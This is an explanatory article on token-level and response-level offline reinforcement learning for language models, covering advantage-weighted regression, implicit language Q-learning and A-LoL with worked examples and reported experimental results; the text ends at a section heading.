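# Token-level value-weighted offline training of language models

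## Language generation as reinforcement learning on fixed data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers usually adapt a model to a task by fine-tuning it on example texts, which makes the tokens in those examples more probable. Value-weighted offline training is a variation on fine-tuning for examples that come with scores. The developer uses the scores to estimate how much each token, or each whole response, helped, and gives the better ones more weight in training. Some closely related methods fine-tune as usual and apply these estimates later, when the model generates text. "Offline" means that the texts are fixed, so nobody generates or scores new ones during training. The ideas come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions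 to earn later reward.

Suppose a software company has 10,000 technical-support chats, each marked 1 if the customer's problem was solved and 0 if it was not, and wants to train a model that answers customers well. Levine's *Offline RL and Large Language Models* discusses a similar case, in which one support expert is friendly, another is technically savvy, and neither is good at everything. Copying the experts only in successful chats can miss good behavior, because the friendly expert may calm an angry customer and then give a wrong answer, so that the whole chat scores 0. It can also copy mistakes, because an expert may make an error early on, repair it later and end with a score of 1. A method that could separate good tokens from bad ones within a chat might combine the calm opening of one chat with the competent repair in another, and so solve problems that no expert in the log ever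 solved. Levine claims this only in principle, and only for a model that already represents things like a customer's mood.

### States, actions and rewards for text

*CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising the training of language models, lists two widely used formulations: one treats each token as an action, and the other treats the whole response as a single action.

At the token level, the state, s, is all the text so far, including the customer's messages and any part of the reply already written. The action, a, is the next token. Adding it to the text gives the next state deterministically, until the model emits an end-of-turn token. Then the customer answers, and the answer joins the state. The reward, r, is a number that measures success, here the 1 or 0 at the end of the chat. The policy, π(a|s), is the language model, which gives each possible next token a probability. Snell, Kostrikov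 and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* that the true state of a dialogue includes things outside the text, such as the other speaker's state of mind, so the text is strictly an observation of the state and may be incomplete.

Three quantities then describe how well things are going:

- The state value V(s) is the expected future reward from the text so far, if the policy writes the rest.
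- The action value Q(s,a) is the same expectation after one particular next token joins the text.
- The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better that token is than what the policy would produce on average at that point.

If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V is the probability of success from the current point. V is also the average of Q over the policy's own choices, so the advantages at any one point average to zero. Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount slightly below 1 (Snell and colleagues use 0.99), but the formulas below leave it out. Levine gives an example from a model trained to avoid toxic comments on Reddit, in which the word "censor" had a negative advantage.

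Within a turn there is no reward and the transition is deterministic, so Q(s,a) equals the value of the text with that token added. A token's advantage is therefore the change it makes in expected success. For example, if the probability of success starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and finally 1 over the four tokens of a successful reply, their advantages are +0.1, −0.3, +0.5 and +0.2.

The other formulation treats the whole response, y, as one action and the prompt, x, as the only state. *From r to Q* (2024) calls this the contextual-bandit framing, after the problem in which an agent makes one choice and receives one payoff. Q(x,y) is the reward of the response, V(x) is the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt, and the advantage is reward minus V. For the four-token reply, the advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the sum of the four token advantages. But a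 response-level method gives all four tokens +0.5, including the second one, which was harmful. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects that this framing leaves no room for feedback on individual tokens.

Choosing a reply token by token also makes the search for a good one more manageable. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) uses a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens and actions of up to 256 tokens, which gives 32,016 to the power 256 possible actions. Working token by token reduces this to 256 successive choices among 32,016 options, about 8.2 million in all. In a comparison by Snell and colleagues, the token-level advantage was clearer in speed than in final score. They used a game in which a model asks questions about a hidden picture, losing a point for each turn until the picture becomes predictable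 and two more whenever the answer is "yes" or "no". Their token-level method, implicit language Q-learning, scored −5.57 and took 5.1 seconds per dialogue. A version that treated whole utterances as actions scored −5.89 and took 22.1 seconds because it had to generate and rank several candidates. CHAI, an older utterance-level method, also scored −5.57 and took 12.1 seconds, though its results varied more with its settings.

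### Why one score says little about each token

In the support log, each conversation is scored once, after the last message. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) describes this as typical of dialogue, where success or failure is clear only when the conversation is over. A score of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information about hundreds or thousands of token choices. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those choices led to the reward.

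Working out which tokens caused an outcome gets harder as tasks grow. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem, puts a response to a school-level maths problem at around 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. A model that works through a software task with tools may use far more, and one reported set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an attempt fails because of one wrong step at turn 3, a method that spreads the outcome evenly penalises dozens of correct later steps as heavily as the mistake. Spreading a reward evenly can also reinforce mistakes, because, as *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization* points out, a program that earns a positive reward may still contain useless or harmful lines.

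According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the usual methods compute an advantage from the complete text and give every token the same signal, and it remains an open question whether finer methods, which train each value estimate partly on the estimate at the next step, can do better. The finer methods need a critic, a learned model that predicts V, Q or both. A critic can assign credit only by comparing similar texts. If chats that open with an apology succeed more often than similar chats that do not, the apology gets a positive advantage. Almost no long passage occurs twice in a log, so the accuracy of the critic's estimates depends on how well it generalises from similar passages.

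More data will not always solve the problem. Zhang constructs a case where the log doesn't determine even the sign of a token's credit. A hidden coin flip decides the situation, the speaker sees the coin and chooses between two actions accordingly, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The first action might always work while the second works only in the situation where the speaker used it, or the reverse might be true. The log would look the same either way, but the true effect of choosing the first action over the second is +1/2 in one case and −1/2 in the other. This is a serious worry for the support chats, whose experts may have had the customer's account history on screen while they typed. It is a much smaller worry when a language model wrote the logged responses from the logged prompts, because nothing outside the text guided its choices. Even then, the log must contain both alternatives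 for a comparison to be possible.

### Offline and online training, and three kinds of imitation

Online training deals with uncertain credit by testing new responses. The current policy generates them, and a person, a program or a learned reward model scores them. The developer then updates the policy and repeats the cycle. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best-known such method for language models. Snell and colleagues argue that for dialogue, it requires either conversations with real people, which are slow and expensive, or a simulator that responds as people do, which may not be feasible. Offline training needs neither because it uses only the log. But if its estimates wrongly favour some reply, there are no new scores to reveal the error.

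The simplest offline method is plain imitation, also called behavioural cloning or supervised fine-tuning, which does not use the scores. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded tokens. The resulting behaviour model, written μ below, approximates the mixture of people or programs that produced the data. Hong and colleagues note that such a policy can only be as good as the behaviour it copies.

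Filtered imitation drops the low-scoring texts and imitates the rest. Snell and colleagues tried keeping the top 10, 20 or 30 per cent of dialogues in the picture game and reported the best of the three results. With the penalty for yes-or-no answers, filtering raised the score from −10.85 to −7.48. Without that penalty it made almost no difference (−5.25 against −5.07), because the recorded questions were already close to optimal for the simpler reward. Filtering therefore helps when a log contains a minority of good texts among worse ones. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on agents that carry out tasks on websites, uses filtered imitation mostly as a baseline and reports that it tends to fall short of fuller reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning. One possible reason is that a filter keeps or drops whole texts. In the support log, it would drop the friendly expert's calm opening along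 with the wrong answer that followed, and keep every mistake in a chat that ended well.

Reward-weighted imitation multiplies the loss on each text by its reward instead of applying a cut-off. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that this is ordinary cross-entropy training towards a reweighted version of the data, and that plain fine-tuning is the special case in which every reward equals 1. When rewards are only 1 or 0, reward weighting is the same as filtering. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces the idea to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and by Peters and Schaal in 2007. It also shows that one round of training multiplies each action's probability by its expected return, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Repeated rounds can improve the policy much further, but each further round needs fresh samples from the improved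 policy, so a fixed log supports only one.

When rewards are non-negative, this kind of imitation maximizes only a lower bound on the policy's expected reward. Expected reward equals the average, over the logged data, of reward times ρ, where ρ is the probability of the text under the policy divided by its probability under the source of the data. Because ρ is never less than 1 + log ρ, replacing ρ with 1 + log ρ gives a lower bound, which is the reward-weighted imitation objective apart from a constant. The two expressions are equal only at ρ = 1. At ρ = 2, 1 + log ρ is 1.69, and at ρ = 10 it is 3.30, so when a policy makes a good response ten times as likely, the bound counts only about a third of that. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports this result from Qin and Springenberg, who therefore call fine-tuning a loose bound on the reinforcement-learning objective and, as a remedy,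 multiply the loss by a limited version of ρ.

### Deriving the exponential weight

A model can be trained to imitate each token in proportion to its reward, but this weighting is rather arbitrary, because adding 10 to every reward would change the weights a great deal without changing the task. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived a different weight from an explicit goal, working with simulated robots and animated characters. Their argument also applies to text, with tokens in place of movements.

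The goal is to choose tokens with high Q while staying close to the behaviour model. Closeness matters because estimates of Q deserve trust only for tokens that the log contains, and because Peng and colleagues measure improvement at the states that the old policy visited, which is a fair approximation only while the new policy visits similar ones. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

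KL(π‖μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, positive otherwise, and infinite if π gives any probability to a token that μ rules out. For a given text s, the problem is to find the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − η KL(π‖μ)

subject to their adding up to 1. The weight temperature η sets the price of moving away from the data. (Peng and colleagues begin with a hard limit on the divergence and obtain the temperature as the multiplier attached to that limit. They write it β and use η for something else.)

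To solve the problem, differentiate with respect to the probability of each token and set the result to zero. With α as the multiplier for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, this gives

Q(s,a) − η [log π(a|s) − log μ(a|s) + 1] − α = 0

Solving for log π(a|s) leaves log μ(a|s) + Q(s,a)/η plus terms that are the same for every token. Taking exponentials gives the optimal policy:

π⋆(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η) / Z(s)

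Here Z(s) is the sum of μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η) over all tokens, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy π⋆ maximizes the original objective because that objective equals η log Z(s) − η KL(π‖π⋆). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π⋆. Subtracting V(s) from every Q(s,a) does not change π⋆, because the factor exp(−V(s)/η) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The advantage can therefore replace Q, and a bonus of 10 points added to every token's value has no effect.

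This formula describes an ideal set of probabilities for each text. To get a usable model, Peng and colleagues project it onto a neural network πθ, where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, by minimising KL(π⋆‖πθ) averaged over the recorded texts. Only one part of that divergence depends on θ, namely −Σₐ π⋆(a|s) log πθ(a|s). Substituting the formula for π⋆ turns it into an average over tokens drawn from μ, and the log already consists of such tokens. The training loss becomes

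− average over recorded tokens of exp(A(s,a)/η) log πθ(a|s)

which is the familiar cross-entropy loss with a weight on each token. Nobody needs to compute μ's probabilities, since frequent tokens turn up frequently in the data without help. Tokens absent from the log never enter the loss, and for this reason Peng and colleagues consider the method less exposed than other value-based ones to errors about untried actions. All the weights are positive, so even a bad token gets some imitation. It loses probability only because its rivals gain more.

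An exact projection would divide each weight by Z(s), but the final loss of Peng and colleagues omits this division. The omission would be harmless if the network could fit every text separately, but its parameters are shared, so texts with a large Z(s) have more influence on training. When the weight uses advantages, Z(s) is 1 where all tokens are equally good and rises where the choice of token matters, so the uneven influence is tolerable. When the weight uses raw returns, the factor exp(V(s)/η) reappears and texts from easy situations dominate. At η = 0.1, a text with a 90 per cent chance of success would outweigh one with a 50 per cent chance by a factor of 55, regardless of how good the tokens are.

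Experiments support this, at least for robots. In tests by Peng and colleagues, removing V from the exponent noticeably lowered performance. On a simulated running task, their method earned 9,136 points, while the older reward-weighted method, which neither uses V nor reuses earlier data, earned 1,400. Language-model researchers have since applied the same weight to whole responses. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) trains a small model on several scored responses per prompt. It weights each response by the exponential of its advantage divided by a temperature, then divides that weight by the sum of these exponentials across the prompt's responses. This division in effect restores an estimate of the missing Z.

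### A worked example with three tokens

In an invented example, a customer writes that the screen has flickered since a driver update. Of the recorded replies, 60% begin with "Restart", which opens a standard instruction, 30% with "Sorry", and 10% with "Which", which opens a question about the graphics card. Q is the success rate of chats that continue from each token, which is 0.4 for "Restart", 0.6 for "Sorry" and 0.8 for "Which". V is the average of these values weighted by how often each token occurs, or 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.5.

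| First token | Probability in the data | Q | Advantage | Weight at η = 0.5 | New probability at η = 0.5 | Weight at η = 0.1 | New probability at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 1.22 | 0.35 | 2.72 | 0.27 |
| Which | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.30 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 20.09 | 0.66 |

At η = 0.5 the policy shifts a little towards the better openings, and expected success rises from 0.50 to 0.54. At η = 0.1 the rarest opening becomes the most likely and expected success reaches 0.72, while the KL divergence grows from 0.04 to 1.06. As η grows without limit, the policy returns to plain imitation, and as η approaches zero, all the probability moves to "Which". At η = 0.1, always opening with "Which" would give an objective of 0.57, below the 0.61 for the mixture in the table, because the divergence of 2.30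 outweighs the gain in expected success to 0.80.

Minimising the weighted loss gives the same probabilities, which can be checked by adding up the weights. Out of 1,000 recorded replies, 600 begin with "Restart" and have a weight of about 0.37 each, for a total of 221. The weights of the 300 replies that begin with "Sorry" total 815, and those of the 100 that begin with "Which" total 2,009. Dividing each total by their sum gives 7, 27 and 66 per cent. Two thirds of the training signal therefore comes from a tenth of the replies, which may help explain why large weights can make training unsteady. Peng and colleagues cap the weights.

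The table assumes that Q is known. Suppose the company has no critic and puts each chat's own outcome, 1 or 0, into the exponent. A token that succeeds with probability q then has an average weight proportional to 1 + q (exp(1/η) − 1), which grows linearly with q rather than exponentially. At a temperature of η = 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Filtered imitation gives the same values to two decimals, and lowering η further does not change them at that precision. Peng and colleagues found that observed returns were a workable substitute for smoother estimates on some of their tasks, but a simulated runner collects reward at every step, while a support chat gets one score at the end. With such scores, the exponential weight improves on a filter only if the outcomes of many similar chats are first averaged into an estimate of Q.

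## Learning a value for every token: implicit language Q-learning

Averaging the outcomes of similar chats gives an estimate of Q, but an average can undervalue a good token. If most support experts who open with the right question about a graphics card then bungle the repair, the question gets a low Q, even though a competent expert could have done well from there. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates how well a chat could go if the later tokens came from the better choices in the log. While the model writes, these estimates shift the token probabilities of an ordinary fine-tuned model. The method is still in use, and *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats it as one of two popular approaches to offline fine-tuning.

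### Joining the good parts of mediocre records

Ordinary people produce few excellent conversations, but their mediocre ones contain good parts, and the case for ILQL is that a model can combine those parts into better behaviour than any single example in the data shows. Snell and colleagues illustrate part of the argument with the task of writing the most positive film review possible. Good reviews in the data tend to begin "The movie was" and bad ones "The movie wasn't". But the very best also begin "The movie wasn't", perhaps because they continue "just good, it was the best of the year".

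For example, suppose every review that begins "The movie was" scores 0.6, while a fifth of those that begin "The movie wasn't" score 1 and the rest score 0. The average after "wasn't" is 0.2, so a method that relies on averages picks "was" and scores 0.6. But the model also chooses the words that follow "wasn't", so if it can choose a continuation that scores 1, "wasn't" is worth 1. Snell and colleagues call the averaging approach single-step reinforcement learning, because it measures how good the recorded behaviour is and improves on it once. ILQL is a multi-step method. It improves the estimates for late tokens, uses them to revise the estimates for earlier tokens, and repeats.

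A strict filter would also solve the film example, since it would keep only the reviews that score 1. Filtering fails when no record is good throughout. The friendly expert's chat in the support log ended badly, but its calm opening led to a situation that also occurs in successful chats, a calm customer with a faulty driver. Those chats show that success is possible from that situation, so a multi-step method can credit the calming words even though their own chat failed. Researchers call this trajectory stitching.

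The clearest evidence for stitching comes from simulated robots. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) tested implicit Q-learning, the multi-step method on which ILQL is based, on six maze tasks. The data for the larger mazes contained few or no good routes from start to goal. Implicit Q-learning had a total normalised score of 378, against 125 for a single-step method and 134 for imitating the best tenth of the records. Multi-step learning helped much less on nine running tasks, where the data already included many near-optimal runs, and the three methods scored 692, 685 and 666 respectively.

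### From whole replies to single tokens

Dialogue researchers first tried this kind of learning on whole replies. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that negotiates as the seller in dialogues about Craigslist advertisements. Its reward is ten times the ratio of sale price to list price, with a penalty of 20 if the negotiation ends in rejection. A fine-tuned GPT-2 drafts five replies, the system samples five prices, and a critic scores all 25 combinations. The system then samples one combination, with higher-scoring ones more likely.

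CHAI also uses the drafts in training. Ordinary Q-learning trains Q towards the reward plus the highest Q available at the next state. But the critic was trained only on recorded replies, so it will badly overestimate the value of some other possible replies. CHAI therefore takes the highest Q among five replies that the language model drafted in advance, since these at least resemble the data.

In negotiations with five simulated buyers, the best variant of CHAI closed a deal 88.7 per cent of the time and earned 67 per cent of the list price on average, counting failures as zero. The fine-tuned language model alone closed 32.9 per cent and earned 21 per cent. An older system with hand-designed dialogue moves earned almost the same revenue as CHAI, 66 per cent, but closed fewer deals. In a user study, 16 people rated CHAI's conversation as more coherent and more human-like than the plain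 language model's. Verma and colleagues tried three ways of restraining the critic and found little difference in revenue between them, so they credit most of the gain to combining a language model with a critic.

CHAI can choose only among its drafts, and drafting takes time. Implicit Q-learning, developed by Kostrikov and colleagues, needs no drafts. It estimates the best available value from recorded actions alone, so training never relies on Q-values for actions outside the data. Snell and colleagues adapted this idea to tokens.

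### How ILQL learns its values

ILQL trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict both Q and V at every position in a text. V is one number for the text so far, while Q is a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary.

Q learns from the text one token later. For each recorded token, training minimises the squared error

(r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))²

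where s′ is the text after that token and γ is the discount, 0.99. Training one value estimate towards another made one step later is known as bootstrapping. At the last token of a chat there is no later value, so Q learns the final reward directly, and repeated updates carry that information back through the text. Because the error is squared, Q settles at an average over the replies that customers gave. Bootstrapping lets one chat's success raise the value of tokens in another, which is impossible if each token learns only from its own chat's outcome. The price is that an error in a late value spreads to the tokens before it. Distance also weakens the signal: with a discount of 0.99 at every token, a reward 100 tokens away counts for only 37 per cent of its size.

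If V were the ordinary average of Q, this would be single-step learning. ILQL makes V optimistic instead, by means of an expectile loss. Let u = Q(s,a) − V(s) for a recorded token. The loss is

τu² if u is positive, and (1 − τ)u² if u is negative.

At τ = 0.5, tokens with Q above and below V have equal weight in the loss, and V is the mean of Q. At τ = 0.9, a token with Q above V has nine times the weight of one with Q below V. If half the recorded tokens at some point have Q = 0 and the other half have Q = 1, the expected loss is ½τ(1 − V)² + ½(1 − τ)V². This is smallest when τ(1 − V) = (1 − τ)V, which gives V = τ. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the data.

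The expectile spares ILQL from searching for the highest Q in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. Most of them never followed the text in question, so the highest Q would often be a mistake. But V falls short of the best choice when that choice is rare. If a fraction p of the recorded tokens has a value of 1 and the rest have 0, then

V = τp / [τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)].

In the film example p is 0.2, so "wasn't" is worth 0.37 at τ = 0.7 and 0.69 at τ = 0.9. Only the second value is higher than the 0.6 for "was". If the good continuation appears in only one record in a hundred, V is 0.08 even at τ = 0.9.

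Raising τ further makes V depend on a few high estimates, some of which may be high only by error, and Kostrikov and colleagues warn that it also makes optimisation harder. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high τ lowered the total return of implicit Q-learning on control tasks by 16.2 per cent. Snell and colleagues tried 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on most of their tasks, but only 0.6 for writing Reddit comments.

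Kostrikov and colleagues kept a separate V, although it would be simpler to apply the expectile loss directly to Q's training target. Without V, a reply that happened to meet a very patient customer would get too high a value, because the loss would treat luck as skill. The separate V lets the method favor the expert's better choices while still averaging over the customers' moods.

Optimism makes overestimates more harmful, because V is trained towards the highest Q values and passes them on to earlier tokens. ILQL therefore uses two Q heads, small output modules with different random initial weights, and trains V on the lower of their predictions. If the heads predict 0.9 and 0.5 for a token, V learns from 0.5, so an overestimate affects V only if both heads make it. The extra head needs little computation, but taking the minimum biases the values downwards. The heads can also make the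 same mistakes because they share a transformer.

ILQL gets further protection from a target network, a slowly moving copy of the value network that supplies the Q predictions for training V. Without it, V and Q would each be trained on the other's latest predictions, and an error could reinforce itself. After each update, the copy moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current network, so it takes about 140 updates to absorb half of a sudden change. The copy requires memory for another whole transformer, and it slows the spread of new information.

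All of this concerns recorded tokens. When the model writes, it needs a Q for every token in the vocabulary, and the losses so far give the network no guidance about tokens that never occurred. ILQL therefore adds a penalty for each recorded token a:

−α log [exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)]

where the sum runs over all tokens b. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with Q values in place of a language model's scores. It pushes Q up for the recorded token and down for the others, a form of conservatism, and it adds almost no computation. But it also distorts the values. With a large α, Q reflects how common a token is as well as how much reward it brings. Snell and colleagues found that removing unlikely tokens from the behaviour model's choices often worked too, but they preferred the penalty because it needed less tuning during generation.

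### Applying the values while the model writes

ILQL leaves the behaviour model μ as fine-tuning produced it and brings in the values only during generation:

log π(a|s) = log μ(a|s) + β[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since β is 1/η, this is the ideal policy from the three-token example. V again cancels out of the final probabilities, so it affects them only through the training of Q. A developer can change β without retraining. Snell and colleagues also tried weighted training on the same values but preferred this adjustment at decoding.

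A large β magnifies mistakes in the estimated values. At β = 16, one of the settings Snell and colleagues tried, overrating a token by one point multiplies its weight by about 8.9 million. That could make a token with a one-in-a-million probability under μ the most likely choice, which is why the penalty on unrecorded tokens matters.

Results with an infinite β, where the choice of each token depends only on Q, fit this explanation. In the picture game, with α at 1, this setting gave ILQL its best score under the yes-or-no penalty. In the word game Wordle, with α at 0.0001, ILQL lost every game at this setting. The two tasks differ in other ways, but Snell and colleagues also report that decoding from Q without μ required careful tuning of α in early experiments.

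ILQL needs three transformers during training: the behaviour model, the value network and the slow copy. Generating text requires only the first two. Snell and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Wordle and the misleading opening

Snell and colleagues built an artificial set of Wordle games to test whether ILQL can recognise a good opening when most games containing it go badly. In Wordle, the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. A strong player, who always chose the most informative word, supplied 9 per cent of the games. A saboteur, who copied the strong player's first two guesses and then repeated them for the rest of the game, supplied 45.5 per cent. The remaining 45.5 per cent came from a mediocre player, who guessed at random half the time and otherwise picked a random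 word that fitted the clues. Only about one in six games with the strong opening continued well, so the opening looked bad on average.

ILQL more often assigned higher Q values to the strong player's path than to the mediocre player's, while the single-step method did the reverse. The single-step method was ILQL with τ = 0.5, so the expectile probably caused the difference. This supports the claim about values, but Snell and colleagues report no game scores for these data, so it is unclear how much better ILQL would have played.

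They do report scores for human games, which they reconstructed from 214,930 results on Twitter. The posts showed only the coloured clues, so the researchers filled in words that fitted them. With one point lost per wrong guess, ILQL scored −2.13, the single-step method −2.23, filtered imitation −2.38 and plain imitation −2.61. The strong player from the artificial data scored −1.75. Multi-step learning saved only a tenth of a guess per game. More optimism did not help, since the best score at τ = 0.9 was −2.26, slightly below the single-step method's. The gap may have been so small because people seldom waste a good opening on purpose.

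### The picture game under three rewards

Snell and colleagues trained models for the picture game on the Visual Dialogue data set under three rewards. The standard reward counts only the turns. The "y/n" reward adds the penalty for answers of exactly "yes" or "no", and the "conservative y/n" reward extends that penalty to answers containing expressions such as "maybe", "looks" or "can't".

| Method | Standard | y/n | Conservative y/n |
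|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step method | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered imitation | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Plain imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

Under the standard reward, the methods are practically equal. Under "y/n", learned values helped a great deal, but most of the gain did not require multi-step learning, since the single-step method closed 94 per cent of the gap between plain imitation and ILQL. The remaining difference was 0.34, with reported margins of 0.13 and 0.14. ILQL's score was also the best of 12 settings, while the single-step method's was the best of four. ILQL achieved that score with τ = 0.7. With τ = 0.9 it reached only −5.89, level with the single-step method.

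The results with the conservative reward are better evidence for multi-step learning. ILQL led by 1.06 points, and its best setting at each of the three values of τ beat the single-step method by about a point.

Another comparison supports using the expectile instead of searching the vocabulary. Snell and colleagues trained a version of ILQL that changed only Q's target, using the highest Q among all tokens. Under "y/n" it scored −7.32, far below ILQL's −5.57, even though it also penalized unrecorded tokens.

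Avoiding yes-or-no questions reduced performance on the original task only slightly. The model trained on the "y/n" reward scored −5.41 under the standard reward, against −5.21 for the model trained on that reward. The standard model scored −11.12 under the "y/n" reward. The published dialogues look less impressive than the scores. In one, the model trained on the conservative reward asks about the colour of people's shirts and trousers, then asks about both again.

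These results come from 2022 experiments with GPT-2 small, which is tiny by today's standards, and the Wordle models were trained from scratch. They show how the methods compared at that scale, but not how much a modern model would gain. Snell and colleagues also did not include an online method in the comparison, which the later benchmark LMRL-Gym did.

Methods that value whole replies were slower in the picture game, and their quality depended on the number of drafts. CHAI scored −7.03 with four drafts, −5.87 with eight and −5.57 with 16, matching ILQL at 16. CHAI also needed over 30 hours on a data-centre GPU to prepare alternative replies for training.

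Multi-step learning made a bigger difference for whole responses than for tokens. The per-response version of ILQL scored −5.89, while the single-step version of the same method scored −7.35.

### When histories never repeat

Stitching requires two records to reach the same situation, but long texts almost never repeat word for word. If a value network memorised the whole log and could not generalise, each text would have only one recorded continuation beyond the first few tokens. V would then equal the Q of that one token whatever the value of τ, Q would equal the chat's own discounted outcome, and ILQL would turn into training on observed returns. So when ILQL estimates the best action in the data, it relies on the network to treat different texts as the same situation. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that implicit Q-learning draws on the network's capacity to generalise.

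Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, worked out how much data stitching could need in the worst case. They analysed a conservative method that treats every history as separate. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that shrinks faster with more data, they bound its loss of expected reward by

√(C · M · T³ / N)

where N is the number of recorded steps, T is the length of a history, M is the number of possible histories, and C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's behaviour. If k different observations are possible at each step, M exceeds k to the power T, so the data requirement grows exponentially with length.

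The bound improves greatly if the network compresses histories into summaries that keep only what matters for the next decision, because the number of summaries then replaces M. In a support chat, a summary might record the fault, the remedies already tried and the customer's mood. Imperfect summaries add an extra error to the bound.

To encourage such summaries, Hong and colleagues added a training loss that gives two histories similar internal representations when they lead to similar rewards and similar next observations. In the harder version of a three-dimensional maze, this raised the average reward of another offline method from 0.43 to 0.58. On human Wordle games it made almost no difference to ILQL, which scored −2.21 without the extra loss and −2.19 with it. Ordinary ILQL training reduced this loss even when it was not part of the training objective, which suggests that the network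 was already learning useful summaries.

Wordle is an easy case, however. A game lasts at most 60 tokens (five letters and five colours for each of six guesses), and the player needs to know only a short list of constraints on the hidden word. A support chat can run to thousands of tokens, and it is much harder to tell from the text whether a customer has misunderstood an instruction or is about to give up. Snell and colleagues cut every text off at 1,024 tokens or fewer, so their experiments do not reach that length.

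## One advantage per response: offline policy gradients

ILQL has to estimate the value of thousands of unfinished texts, although the logged data contains scores only for finished ones. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by treating each response as a single action. Its method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL), compares a response's score with the average score that the starting model gets on similar prompts, and trains the model to imitate the response only if it scored higher.

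When a response has only one score, there is a good case for using a single advantage for the whole response. A token critic predicts a value at every position, but only the last prediction can be checked directly against the logged score, and bootstrapping carries errors back to earlier positions. The average score for a prompt is easier to learn because it can be fitted to the actual scores of finished responses. Training can still affect tokens differently, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a token that mostly appears in good responses gains more than one that mostly appears in bad ones. A-LoL also works with any function that scores finished text, including a sum of several classifiers, and doesn't require scores for partial text.

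The argument is strongest for short responses. In Baheti and colleagues' main experiment, the model wrote at most 128 tokens. They acknowledge that a single advantage may not suit multi-turn conversations, where individual utterances may have their own rewards.

### From expected reward to A-LoL

The goal is to raise the policy's expected reward,

J(θ) = average over prompts x of Σ_y R(x,y) πθ(y|x)

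where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Only πθ depends on the parameters, and its gradient equals πθ ∇log πθ. Multiplying and dividing by πref, the probability of the response under the frozen reference model, gives

∇J = average over x, and over y drawn from πref, of R(x,y) · ρ(x,y) · ∇log πθ(y|x)

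where ρ is the importance ratio πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x). The last factor is the one that ordinary fine-tuning uses, so the method is fine-tuning with two multipliers. Baheti and colleagues call this version R-LoL.

The formula requires responses sampled from the reference model, but A-LoL uses the recorded ones instead. This is a reasonable approximation because the reference model was already fine-tuned on the same log, but it can be rough. The main experiment used conversations with an AI assistant in which people had marked the better of two responses. A 52-billion-parameter model had written those responses, while the reference model had 7 billion parameters. On test prompts, a reward model scored the preferred recorded responses at 50.3 on average and the reference model's own responses at 44.7.

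A-LoL then replaces the reward with an advantage, R(x,y) − V(x), where V(x) is the reference model's expected reward on that prompt. In the exact formula, the V term averages to zero, because the average of ρ ∇log πθ over the reference model's responses is the gradient of Σ_y πθ(y|x), and that sum is always 1. Subtracting V therefore only reduces noise. A-LoL uses the frozen reference model's value to save computation, since the more natural choice, the current policy's value, changes with every update.

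The choice of V matters once A-LoL discards responses with negative advantages, because V then determines which data remain. As the policy improves, a response can score below the policy's current average and still be kept.

To estimate V, Baheti and colleagues put a small network on top of the frozen reference model. They sampled one response from the reference model for each of 280 validation prompts, scored the responses with a reward model, and trained the small network to predict the scores. This took about ten minutes. A-LoL therefore still requires generating some responses and scoring them. The support company in the earlier example has no score for a reply that nobody sent. It would have to train a reward model first, or fit V to the recorded scores, in which case V would estimate the experts' average score instead of the model's.

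### Why the ratio needs limits

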